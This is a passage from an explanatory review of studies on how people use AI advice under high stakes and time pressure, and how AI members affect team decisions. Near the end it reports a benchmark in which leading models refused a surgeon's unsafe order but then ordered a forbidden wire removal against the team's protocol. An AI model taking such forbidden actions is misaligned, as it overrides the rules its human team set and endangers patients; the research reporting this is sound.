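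Time pressure often accompanies high stakes but could affect the use of AI advice differently. Someone in a hurry may accept the AI's answer to save time, or stick with a first impression because considering advice takes time.

### Why higher stakes should encourage checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn the first prediction into a formula. They imagine a person who sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or works the case out alone. Accepting costs nothing, but working it out takes effort. A person who weighs the expected results accepts the AI's answer when:

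a ≥ h − c / (g + l)

Here a is the chance that the AI is right, and h is the chance that the person would be right after working through the case. The burden of that effort is c, the gain from a right answer is g, and the loss from a wrong one is l.

Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 2 cents to the person, a right answer earns 10 cents, and a wrong one costs 10 cents. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If the gain and the loss are each a dollar, the term shrinks to 0.01, and the same person accepts the AI's answers only if they are right at least 79% of the time. Some over-reliance is therefore a sensible way to save effort, and raising the stakes should reduce it.

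This only works if a person who makes the effort would do better than the AI. When h is lower than a, the person should accept the AI's answer however high the stakes are. A junior doctor who can't read a difficult scan gains little from studying it for another ten minutes. The formula also leaves out asking someone else and declining to decide, which are often options at work.

Holstein and colleagues tested a related idea with 180 participants who identified objects in distorted pictures. Everyone could earn up to £1.80, but the researchers varied what they were paid for. One group received 6p for every correct answer. A second received 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had solved the picture themselves. A third received 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had solved the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The third group's bonus reduced over-reliance and made the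 final answers more accurate. The second group's bonus, which applied to every picture, led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy. An employer who rewards staff whenever they disagree with software could have the same problem.

### Do people with more to lose use advice better?

Two papers with the main title *Raising the Stakes* reach opposite conclusions. Johnson's, introduced earlier, reports more over-reliance under higher stakes. Haduong and Smith's, subtitled *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), reports two experiments smaller than their study with 302 workers.

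In the first of these experiments, 85 online workers each judged 16 hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was wrong on about half of them. Forty workers expected a fixed payment, while the other 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake. On half of the reviews, a mistake cost 80 cents from a $2 bonus, so three mistakes would use up the whole bonus. On the other half, a mistake cost 10 cents from a $1 bonus.

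On the reviews with the larger penalty, workers accepted correct advice that contradicted them more often than workers on fixed pay did (a higher RAIR), and rejected wrong advice about as often (a similar RSR). On the reviews with the smaller penalty, they rejected wrong advice less often than workers on fixed pay did. Only the comparison between the two penalties supports Haduong and Smith's conclusion that people reject bad advice better when the stakes are high.

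The differences were also tiny. The effect size for accepting correct advice was a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen result from the high-penalty condition would be higher than one from the fixed-pay condition about 51 times in 100. A difference that small between 85 people could not be statistically significant, so the test presumably counted each decision separately. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so counting them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Final accuracy was no better than guessing, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties.

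A second experiment, with 76 workers, added highlighted words to explain the AI's advice. Workers who faced penalties no longer accepted correct advice significantly more often than those on fixed pay. They rejected wrong advice less often, though this difference was significant only for the small penalty.

Johnson had 52 participants diagnose the fictional bone disease in 40 images, and the AI was wrong on 12 of them. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Its median RSR was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Its median RAIR was 0.67, compared with 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

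This result is more surprising because the bonus rules gave the raised-stakes group more reason to distrust the AI. That group needed 90% accuracy to keep the full bonus and would have lost all of it at 75%. For the low-stakes group, those thresholds were 75% and 60%. Copying the AI every time would have given 70% accuracy, which earned nothing under raised stakes but part of the bonus under low stakes. Participants had practised on cases where the AI was also right 70% of the time, and they had seen the correct answers.

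Longer thought seems to have helped only the low-stakes group. When the AI contradicted a right first answer, low-stakes participants had roughly three times the odds of keeping that answer for each standard deviation increase in decision time. Under raised stakes, Johnson's estimates imply almost no relationship (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson describes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took, but that fits the difference between the groups better than it fits the raised-stakes group. People may also take longer over harder cases, so the figures don't show how extra time would affect decisions on the same case.

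Johnson suggests that participants could not confirm their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to spread the responsibility. This matches Holstein and colleagues' formula, in which extra effort protects against wrong advice only if it improves the person's own answer.

The two papers' results are more similar than their conclusions. In both, people with more at stake accepted a slightly larger share of the correct advice that contradicted them than people with low stakes or fixed pay did, although only Haduong and Smith's difference was statistically significant. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice in either paper, and their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

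### When people can ignore the AI or decline to answer

Participants in those experiments had to look at the AI's advice and give an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made the advice optional. Their participants solved short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that they could rule out with some careful reasoning. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

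In one experiment with 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned straight away whether each answer was right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected the chatbot when it was wrong | 20% | 42% |
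| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Accuracy on one puzzle without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. On these puzzles, participants became better at telling good advice from bad, following more of the good and less of the bad. They still accepted wrong answers more than half the time.

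This doesn't show that money alone would have the same effect, because feedback could have taught participants that the chatbot made mistakes even without a bonus. Many high-stakes jobs don't provide such clear feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) found that players of a naval strategy game, who saw the result only after a series of decisions, often blamed the wrong AI adviser for a failure.

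#### Saying "I don't know"

A professional who is unsure can often put off a decision, for example by ordering another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, though newer models often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often AI gives it.

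Three of the experiments varied the stakes. When participants were paid, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Result | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | Declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated with each question | Declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
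| | Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Rule repeated, advice shown automatically | Declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| | Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people with access to the AI more accurate in all three experiments. Where advice was optional, payment also made them ask for less advice. In the experiment that repeated the rule, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with payment and 5.3 without it. But the AI was almost always wrong, so any general reluctance to use it would have raised accuracy. This experiment, unlike Shaw and Nave's, therefore cannot show whether people became better at recognising bad advice.

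Paying participants did not restore their willingness to decline questions. In the same experiment, paid participants with the AI declined 8% of questions, got 16% right and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Paid participants without the AI would have lost about 3 cents on average, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

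These people had misjudged their chances of being right, but they were not necessarily careless about the money. Answering makes money on average when the chance of being right is above l / (g + l), where g is the gain from a right answer and l is the loss from a wrong one. When both are 10 cents, the threshold is 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to the AI rated theirs at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without it. If the participants with access believed their ratings, answering was the sensible choice.

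When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a person should be at least 50% sure before answering. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand might make people think harder, but it would not change that threshold. The threshold rises only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is nine times the benefit, a person should be at least 90% sure. Many medical decisions have this kind of imbalance, and the experiments with equal gains and losses did not test how people behave when the threshold is that high.

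### Turning to a human expert

In the experiments described so far, the only adviser was an AI. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company and facing a complex decision. The students had to base it on the advice of either an experienced consultant, who was right in 60% of such cases, or a computer program, which was right in 70%.

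Half of the students read that the decision would hardly affect the company's profits, while the others read that a bad decision could threaten its survival. In both groups, a successful decision earned the student €1, so choosing the consultant lowered the expected payment from 70 to 60 cents.

When the consequences were minor, 13 of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31%) when the consequences were serious. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Most students in both groups chose the better adviser, so if serious consequences caused algorithm aversion, they did so only in a minority.

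Filiz and colleagues found a clearer effect among the 99 business students. The share choosing the consultant rose from 12% when the consequences were minor to 36% when they were serious (p = 0.008). The other 51 students leaned slightly the other way, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant when the consequences were minor and 6 of 28 when they were serious. The researchers note that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision, but the difference between the two subgroups may also be partly chance.

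In a 2023 study by some members of the team, people similarly avoided algorithms more for driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files than for matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Those tasks differ in much more than their consequences. The 2026 experiment improves on the comparison by changing only the description of the stakes.

People may prefer the consultant without misjudging the consultant's accuracy. A manager may expect to be able to question a consultant, or to defend the choice more easily afterwards. Neither benefit would have changed the students' payment, but people may bring such habits into a laboratory.

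### Time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to prescribe medicines for sick aliens using rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine earned half marks, so the AI's accuracy was 70%.

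In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half the conditions had a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned red when the time was up, but people could continue. Some participants saw the AI's advice with the question, while others saw it only after giving their own answer.

| Condition | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per alien | Accuracy |
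|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |
| Advice shown first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Advice shown after an answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |

The timer clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came first, but the increase was smaller and may have been due to chance when the advice came second. Accuracy hardly fell in either case, partly because Swaroop and colleagues counted accepting an inferior medicine as over-reliance but still gave it half marks. Seeing the advice first also helped more under time pressure, raising accuracy by 23 percentage points with the timer and 11 without it.

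Relying on the AI under time pressure can therefore be reasonable. At the speeds in the table, people with a timer who saw the advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for those who answered before seeing it. That tradeoff would be good if the aim were to help as many patients as possible, but bad if a single wrong prescription could kill.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team switched the timer on and off. Over-reliance did not increase significantly when advice came first. But people who had worked with the timer kept up much the same pace after it was removed. If this happens at work, the effects of time pressure could last after a busy period ends.

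#### Why the order of advice matters

Other studies have found that time pressure reduces reliance. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, while having less time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the answer one starts from, could explain both results. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop sooner. They would then stay closer to whichever came first, the AI's advice or their own answer.

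In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report results from specialists that fit this explanation. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work. The experts first made their estimates alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

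The experts moved closer to the AI's estimates when a countdown gave them less time. In a statistical model, the weight on the AI's estimates rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the experts' own earlier estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, when estimates were judged only by whether they fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test, experts who switched to the AI's side went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

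Those 38 changes make up 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. Half of them were made with the countdown and half without. Rosbach and colleagues report that time pressure made these mistakes larger, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. That difference could be chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. Some experts might also have made such changes on a second look without AI, because visual estimates vary from one occasion to the next. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided to test this.

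#### When asking the AI takes time

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure, with 485 participants, and found no increase in the use of AI. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a limit. When they consulted it, they followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% without a limit, and correct advice 67% of the time, compared with 80%. Opening a chatbot and reading its reply uses up part of the 30 seconds, whereas Swaroop's participants and Rosbach's pathologists already had the advice in front of them.

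The time limit made it harder for people to recover from bad advice. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. Under time pressure, the share on which people rejected that answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. The share on which they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points. Hurried people may notice that an answer seems wrong but not have time to work out the right one.

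In any workplace that relies on a person to catch an AI's mistakes, telling that person to be sceptical helps only if they also have time to reach a better answer.

### Which of the results really conflict

| Study | Source of stakes or pressure | Could participants check the answer? | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith | Penalties of 10 or 80 cents per mistake | Hardly; accuracy was near chance | Changes to a first answer | Slightly more right advice accepted |
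| Johnson | Bonus of £1.50 or £4.50, and a mild or deadly fictional disease | Partly, by looking for symptoms they had just learned | Changes to an earlier answer, and time | Longer thought, more over-reliance |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Mostly from memory | Declining, accuracy and requests for advice | Less use of wrong advice, few refusals to answer |
| Shaw and Nave, payment | 20 cents and a lottery ticket per right answer, with feedback | Yes, by reasoning | Following or rejecting optional advice | Better separation of right and wrong advice |
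| Filiz and colleagues | An imagined threat to a company | There was no answer to check, only success rates | Choice between a consultant and a program | More chose the consultant (p = 0.056) |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Recommended limit of 60 seconds | Yes, by applying rules on the screen | Agreement with poor advice, speed and accuracy | More over-reliance when advice came first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | Roughly, by eye | Shift towards the AI's estimate | More weight on the AI |
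| Shaw and Nave, time limit | 30 seconds per puzzle | Yes, if time allowed | Following or rejecting optional advice | No clear rise in following, lower accuracy |

Filiz and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that people over-rely on AI under high stakes, because choosing an adviser differs from revising an answer. Their students compared two success rates before seeing any advice, whereas Johnson's participants had an AI's diagnosis in front of them and no human to ask. The same manager could prefer a human consultant when one is available and follow a program's wrong recommendation when one isn't. A hospital could therefore struggle to persuade doctors to adopt a good system and later find that they trust it too much.

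The results on time pressure are also reasonably consistent after accounting for the order of events. Under time pressure, people relied more on the AI when its answer was already on the screen. Their reliance stayed level or fell when they had to request the advice or had just committed to their own answer. No single experiment has tested all of these arrangements, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

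People with more to lose accepted more wrong advice in Johnson's experiment but much less in Shaw and Nave's. The difference may lie in how easily participants could check the answer. A person who thinks longer about a logic puzzle may solve it, but someone who looks longer at an ambiguous image may only become less sure. Feedback is an equally plausible explanation, since only Shaw and Nave's participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

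An experiment could settle this by separately varying the stakes, the feedback and the difficulty of checking. Until someone runs one, there is little reason to assume that higher stakes make people better at spotting an AI's mistakes, particularly in knowledge-intensive tasks, where checking is hard.

### Small payments are weak stand-ins for a life

These participants could lose a bonus of at most £4.50, and the film questions put at most 60 cents at risk. A doctor's decision can put a patient's life at risk, and feeling responsible for another person may affect the doctor in ways that losing a bonus does not.

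Real stakes may affect people in different ways from the small bonuses used in experiments, not just more strongly. A bonus may help a bored participant concentrate, but a doctor treating a patient is probably concentrating already. Much higher stakes could add fear, which might make the doctor more careful or more eager to have a machine share the decision. The payments tested so far are too small to show which effect is more likely.

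Even at this scale, how the payment rule was presented may have made a difference. Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment significantly increased refusals to answer when they repeated the rule with every question, but not when they explained it only once. When they added the reminders, they had also stopped asking participants for confidence ratings, so the reminders may not fully explain the difference. Rosbach's pathologists were the only specialists in any of these experiments, and the researchers varied how much time they had but not the stakes.

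## How teams with an AI member share information, influence and leadership

Groups make many high-stakes decisions. A surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist may meet to choose a cancer patient's treatment, and several officers in a command post may help decide whether to strike. When one person consults an AI, the outcome depends mainly on how that person weighs the advice. In a group, the AI can also affect which facts people mention, whose opinion counts and whether anyone objects.

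None of the experiments described here that put an AI into a human group had real stakes. At most, participants could miss out on a small bonus.

### Types of human-AI team

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) analysed 54 experiments from 53 papers. The most common team by far was one person with one AI, and the most common setting was a game. The AI advised others in 32 of the studies but managed them in only two, so there is little evidence about AI-led teams.

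Hughes and Habli sorted the teams by four features. One is how far members depend on each other's work, which can take four forms:

| Form | How the work fits together | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work separately and someone combines the results | Two radiologists and an AI each read a scan alone |
| Sequential | One member must finish before the next can start | An AI sorts scans by urgency, then a doctor reads them |
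| Reciprocal | Two members at a time go back and forth | A doctor questions a chatbot about a diagnosis |
| Intensive | Everyone works together at once | A resuscitation team treats a patient while an AI monitors the heart rhythm |

The other features are whether members could do each other's jobs, who leads, and how messages travel. Messages may pass through one central person, up and down a chain of command, or freely between all members. The route affects how much influence an AI can have. If its output goes only to a command post's intelligence officer, the others see it only when that officer passes it on. If it appears on a shared screen, everyone sees it before comparing their own views.

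Five combinations of these features each appeared in at least three studies, while eight studies each had a combination found in no other study. Researchers have used the same term for a guard who checks faces with an AI and for two people who fly a photographic mission with an AI. Hughes and Habli therefore doubt that findings about one kind of team easily apply to another.

### What a team has to share

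A shared mental model is the team members' common understanding of the task and each other. In a resuscitation, everyone should know the order of the steps, who manages the airway and who gives the drugs. If software recommends the doses, the team also needs to know what information the software lacks. A doctor who wrongly assumes the software has checked the patient's allergies may not check them.

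Team situation awareness means that each member knows the current facts their own job depends on. Suppose a drone operator in a command post sees an ambulance enter an area that another officer is considering as a target. If that officer doesn't hear about it, the team's awareness has failed, even though the operator knew. It also fails if the officer relies on an AI-generated map made before the ambulance arrived.

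A hidden-profile task tests whether a group pools its facts. Each member knows some of the facts, and the ones that everyone knows point to the wrong answer. For example, all the doctors on a case may know that a patient has a cough and a fever, which suggest pneumonia. One doctor also knows that the patient has just taken a long flight, another knows that one leg is swollen, and a third knows that antibiotics have not helped. Together, these facts suggest a blood clot in the lung, but no doctor alone knows enough to suspect one.

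Groups often fail such tasks. Members tend to compare their preferred answers instead of their facts, and spend more time discussing facts everyone knows, which others can confirm.

### Whose facts the team believes

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested whether an AI member could help. They asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had the most points in favour and the fewest against, but the researchers divided the facts so that Gamma looked worst to each member:

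| Candidate | What one member read | The full record |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 points for, 3 against | 7 points for, 3 against |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta (each) | 4 points for, 2 against | 4 points for, 6 against |

Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex that held all the facts. In the rest, Alex replaced one person and held only the facts that person would have had. The researchers told teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

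| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| The AI's recommendation | – | Gamma | One of the other three |
| Share of commonly known facts that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Share of facts known to only one member that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

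Choosing a candidate at random would have been right 25% of the time. The fully informed AI brought out most of the facts that human teams had left unmentioned, and it reduced the influence of people's first preferences. Among teams without AI, six of the seven correct choices came from teams where someone had preferred Gamma from the start.

Better discussion may not explain the whole improvement, because a team could also succeed by copying the AI. A team that always followed the fully informed version of the AI would have chosen Gamma every time, so the 68% result is augmentation without synergy, the pattern the meta-analyses found on average.

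Teams with the partly informed AI questioned its answers and asked for its advice more often than teams with the fully informed version did, and they spent more time on the facts that only it had. Most teams rejected its wrong recommendation, but 24 of the 28 teams then chose a candidate at least one member had already preferred. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who had favoured Gamma before the discussion.

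Zercher and colleagues suggest that people trust facts that someone else can confirm. Whenever the fully informed AI stated a fact, at least one person on the team had read it too, but nobody could confirm the facts that only the partly informed AI had. If this explanation is right, an AI has the most trouble convincing a team when it shares information that no one else has.

The experiment cannot establish this, because the partly informed AI also recommended the wrong candidate, and teams may have rightly doubted it. They also had two people to challenge it instead of three.

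Replacing a person with an AI that had the same facts barely changed accuracy (29% compared with 28%). But the experiment had so few teams that it could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

Hospital software often has only part of the record. Mia, for instance, had no access to the earlier mammograms that led the Scottish reviewers to dismiss many of its warnings. A hospital could tell its staff which records an AI was given, whereas the students had to work that out themselves. The students also had little at stake, since each received €12 for taking part and €3 more if the team chose correctly.

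### Speaking first and breaking ties

A second doctor or a committee is a common safeguard against one person's mistake, but it is weaker if everyone has seen the same AI advice before discussing the case.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. In the study, 326 online workers predicted whether real defendants from Florida had reoffended within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and the others formed 92 groups of two or three, which had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

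| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was not significantly higher. Compared with individuals, they accepted right advice 13 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often. If a is the AI's accuracy, the resulting change in accuracy is:

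0.13a − 0.15(1 − a)

Groups that follow an AI's advice more than individuals do would be more accurate than individuals when the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases the researchers used, so following it more could make little difference. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same habits would make groups about seven percentage points more accurate than individuals. But the groups in this experiment were no better than individuals at telling which advice to reject.

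The chat logs suggest how the AI gained influence. Its prediction was the first message in every chatroom, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to end a disagreement. One wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The logs don't show how often this happened or how much of the extra reliance it explains.

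If an AI gives its view at the start of a discussion and also breaks the tie, its view is counted twice. It may already have influenced the members, yet its deciding vote is treated as a fresh opinion. The procedure Berger and colleagues tested avoids this by giving the deciding vote to a person who has not seen the AI's advice. A medical team could also ask each doctor to write down a judgement before anyone sees the AI's output.

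More diverse groups relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions, and counted a group as diverse if these effects differed among its members.

Discussion did have some benefits. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, but the gap for groups was only two points. Among people who correctly overruled the AI, those in groups were also more confident in the decision than those working alone (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). That added confidence could help a doctor who has to defend a correct but unpopular diagnosis.

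People working in groups gave the AI more credit for correct decisions, and themselves less, than people working alone did. They didn't shift significantly more blame to the AI for wrong decisions.

The defendants were real, but their cases dated from 2013 and 2014 and the experiment could not affect them. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer. A panel deciding current cases would have more reason to argue, but it might also be more tempted to use a program to settle a dispute when no member wanted to be responsible for the decision.

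### Disagreement and the willingness to speak up

An AI member could be programmed to argue with its group so that the group doesn't agree too soon. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the people in the group. Their 905 participants worked in groups of three, some with one or two AI members. The AI members were either supportive, encouraging others and building agreement, or contrarian, raising doubts and counterarguments.

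The researchers did not tell participants that AI might be present. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Afterwards, participants identified AI members as AI 31% of the time and mistook humans for AI 28% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

Each group had one of three tasks. The analytical task was to rank items by their usefulness for surviving a plane crash in the cold, and experts had ranked the same items. The creative task was to invent a film plot, and the ethical task was to decide whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a larger number of pedestrians. Participants did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes, then did it alone again.

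The table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people. The differences are measured in standard deviations. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can take risks and raise problems without being punished.

| Measure | AI member | Creative | Ethical | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | Contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| | Supportive | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
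| Quality of discussion | Contrarian | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| | Supportive | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Individual improvement | Contrarian | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| | Supportive | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian AI lowers both psychological safety and the quality of discussion. For groups with one AI, the evidence comes mainly from the creative task. A single contrarian AI made little difference to either measure in the ethical task, although the differences between tasks on these measures were not significant after correction for multiple testing. When one person was grouped with two contrarian AIs, psychological safety was about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations lower in all three tasks.

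The evidence that individuals improved is stronger. On the survival task, people who argued with one contrarian AI then moved closer to the experts' ranking than people from all-human groups did. No such gain appeared in the other two tasks. Being challenged may help most when there is a correct answer, as in diagnosing a patient or identifying a vehicle.

The supportive AI raised discussion ratings in all three tasks. Researchers rated the discussions by reading the chats, using a scale that rewarded a clear consensus. An AI programmed to disagree makes consensus harder to reach, so a low score does not necessarily mean the group reasoned badly. In the survival task, discussions with this contrarian AI scored about the same as all-human ones but led to better individual answers.

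The loss of psychological safety could matter more in a hospital than among strangers who meet for ten minutes. A nurse who felt belittled in one meeting may keep quiet about a wrong dose in the next. But the experiment measured how safe people felt, not whether they held back objections, so it cannot show that contrarian AI silences people. It also does not show how people react when they know they are dealing with an AI, as hospital staff normally would. Participants were paid for their time, and their decisions had no consequences.

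### How current models behave as teammates

Zercher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 240 tasks, many based on real accident reports, clinical cases and negotiations. Each model works with other AI models and a scripted teammate that causes a problem, for example by omitting a crucial fact. Models are scored only on tasks they can solve alone when given all the facts, so a failure reflects poor teamwork and not a lack of ability.

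In the tasks that required pooling information, a teammate held the deciding fact without realising that it mattered. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, passed 30%. Most failures occurred because the model did not recognise that information was missing. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to protect patients' data might therefore get a model that solves written cases well but does not ask the nurse what she saw.

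Wu and colleagues also compared the models with people in the studies from which they had built some of the tasks:

| Task | People | People who succeeded | Leading models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose and treat fluid pressing on the heart | 5 groups of emergency medicine residents, in a simulation | 40% | 100% | 86% |
| Combine clues to find who caused a car crash | 15 groups of three students | 93% | 100% | 71% |
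| Notice an allergy while preparing an opioid | 86 pairs of hospital staff, in a simulation | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Object to a spinal tap when nobody has a recent platelet count | 1,013 nurses and doctors, on a written case | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison for the heart patient is much less impressive than it looks. Only five groups of residents took part, so 40% means two groups. The residents also had to find the signs of the illness themselves, whereas in the models' version a scripted nurse reported all her findings. The models showed that they could use pooled information, but they did not have to collect it at the bedside.

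The spinal tap case is more directly about dissent. A low platelet count makes bleeding more likely, and a doctor was pressing to go ahead without checking it. The 79% is an average over several versions of the case, and people were less willing to speak up when the doctor was senior. The models were given a version with a senior doctor and refused every time. An AI member might therefore raise an objection that a junior colleague would not. However, the nurses and doctors were only predicting what they would do, and the models faced no risk to a career.

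A model that refuses a bad order can still go on to give one. In a resuscitation task, a surgeon asked the model to shock a patient who still had a guide wire in a vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered the wire removed so that they could give the shock, which the team's protocol also forbade. Two of the three models did the same when nobody was pressing them. A team that has just seen the AI correct a surgeon might be slow to question its next instruction.

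The models were much less firm when no safety rule was at stake. In negotiations with a teammate who pushed for a slightly worse deal and threatened to leave, the leading models accepted the teammate's offer in 81% of tests and reached the best joint result in only 14%. The loss was small, since their deals still earned about 95% of the possible points.

Models also missed problems that nobody had assigned to them. In one task, a hospital required patients with a latex allergy to have surgery first, but a colleague had put one such patient fourth on the list. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had him moved, while GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In a related purchasing task, Astra spotted the colleague's problem and Opus missed it. In an earlier round of tests, three models from the leading companies acted on such problems in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones. Staff on a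 crowded ward therefore shouldn't assume that the AI will notice problems they have no time to look for.

The models also did poorly when a teammate who held a key fact became upset and stopped contributing. The leading models passed only 45% of these tests. In the car-crash task, the models overall named the right driver in just 20% of runs after the teammate went quiet. In a hospital, that teammate could be a nurse who has stopped talking after a surgeon snapped at her.

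These results suggest that a partly informed AI might now help more than it helped the students choosing a pilot. That chatbot mostly answered questions, and teams seldom told it what they knew. A current model might ask each person what they had read about Gamma and work out the right choice. But the benchmark used scripts and other AI models as teammates, so it does not show whether people would answer those questions or believe the conclusion.

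## Medical decisions and the difficulty of checking expert advice

A doctor can check some AI advice at a glance. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, detection software draws a box around a possible growth, and the doctor looks inside the box. Other advice takes as much knowledge to check as to produce. If a chatbot produces a diagnosis of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels from a patient's notes, a doctor who has never treated that disease would have to work through the whole case to judge the diagnosis, and might still be unsure.

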